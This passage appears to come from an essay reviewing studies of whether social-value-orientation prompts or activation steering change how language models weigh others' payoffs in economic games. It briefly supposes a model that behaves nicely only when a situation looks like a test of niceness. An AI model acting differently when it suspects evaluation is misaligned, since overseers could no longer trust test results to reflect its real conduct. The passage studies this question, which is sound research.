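The prompts in these studies come close to being instructions for how to behave. The fishery prompt described a competitive person as trying to minimise others' outcomes and finding satisfaction in winning. The Mars prompt gave the four categories and the range of angles for each. One player at −15° wrote that its angle made it competitive and that this meant putting its own outcomes first. It spent little on the settlement. Strictly, putting one's own outcomes first describes an individualist, since a competitor wants to finish ahead of others. The model may have been following the everyday meaning of "competitive" rather than applying the weights the angle represents.

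Saponara and colleagues' prompts contain more information, because they include a person's actual choices. But they also state the category, so their results can't show which part the models used. Researchers could find out by changing the prompt in three ways:

1. Show the six choices without the angle or the category.
2. Give the category without the choices.
3. Pair one person's choices with the wrong category, such as generous choices with the word "individualistic".

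If the model's play in the third version matched the word, the label would be the main influence on its behavior. If its play matched the choices instead, the model would at least be inferring an orientation from examples, though it could still be following the prompt's instruction to act accordingly.

A general change in preference should also affect choices in situations that the prompt doesn't mention, and the model's willingness to help should depend on how much it gives up and how much the other gains. If a model has adopted a weight on the other's payoff, it should start helping at about the same ratio of its own loss to the other's gain, whether the choice is about points, office space or hospital beds. A model that is playing a nice character may help no matter how much it gives up, or only when the situation looks like a test of niceness.

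Another approach changes the model's internal activity instead of putting a label in the prompt. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B two versions of a dictator game prompt that differed in one word, "generous" or "selfish". The model gave away 49.1% of the money with "generous" and 22.1% with "selfish". They used the difference in internal activity between the two prompts to construct a direction from selfish to generous, then pushed the model's activity along this direction while it read prompts that assigned no character.

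The effect carried over to other games. In a trust game, the model invested 16.4% of its money without a push, 43.2% when pushed in the generous direction, and 2.8% when pushed the other way. The same push barely changed its answers to three number puzzles with no social content, so the push wasn't simply making it produce larger numbers.

This is better evidence of a general change than any of the persona studies, but the change may not be in the weight on others' payoffs. Pushing the model in the generous direction also raised the lowest offer it would accept in the ultimatum game. Refusing an offer leaves both players with nothing, so someone who cared more about the other player's payoff should be less willing to refuse. A stronger preference for fairness fits both results better. And since the researchers found the direction using the words "generous" and "selfish", it could be an internal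 form of the same instruction.

*Persona Vectors in Games (2026)* found that pushing a model to be more or less altruistic may work in only one direction. Pushing it towards altruism raised its average gift in a dictator game from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. Pushing it away from altruism made it slightly more selfish at first, but a stronger push raised its offers again. The study suggests that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions inside the model, whereas the SVO angle places them on a single scale.
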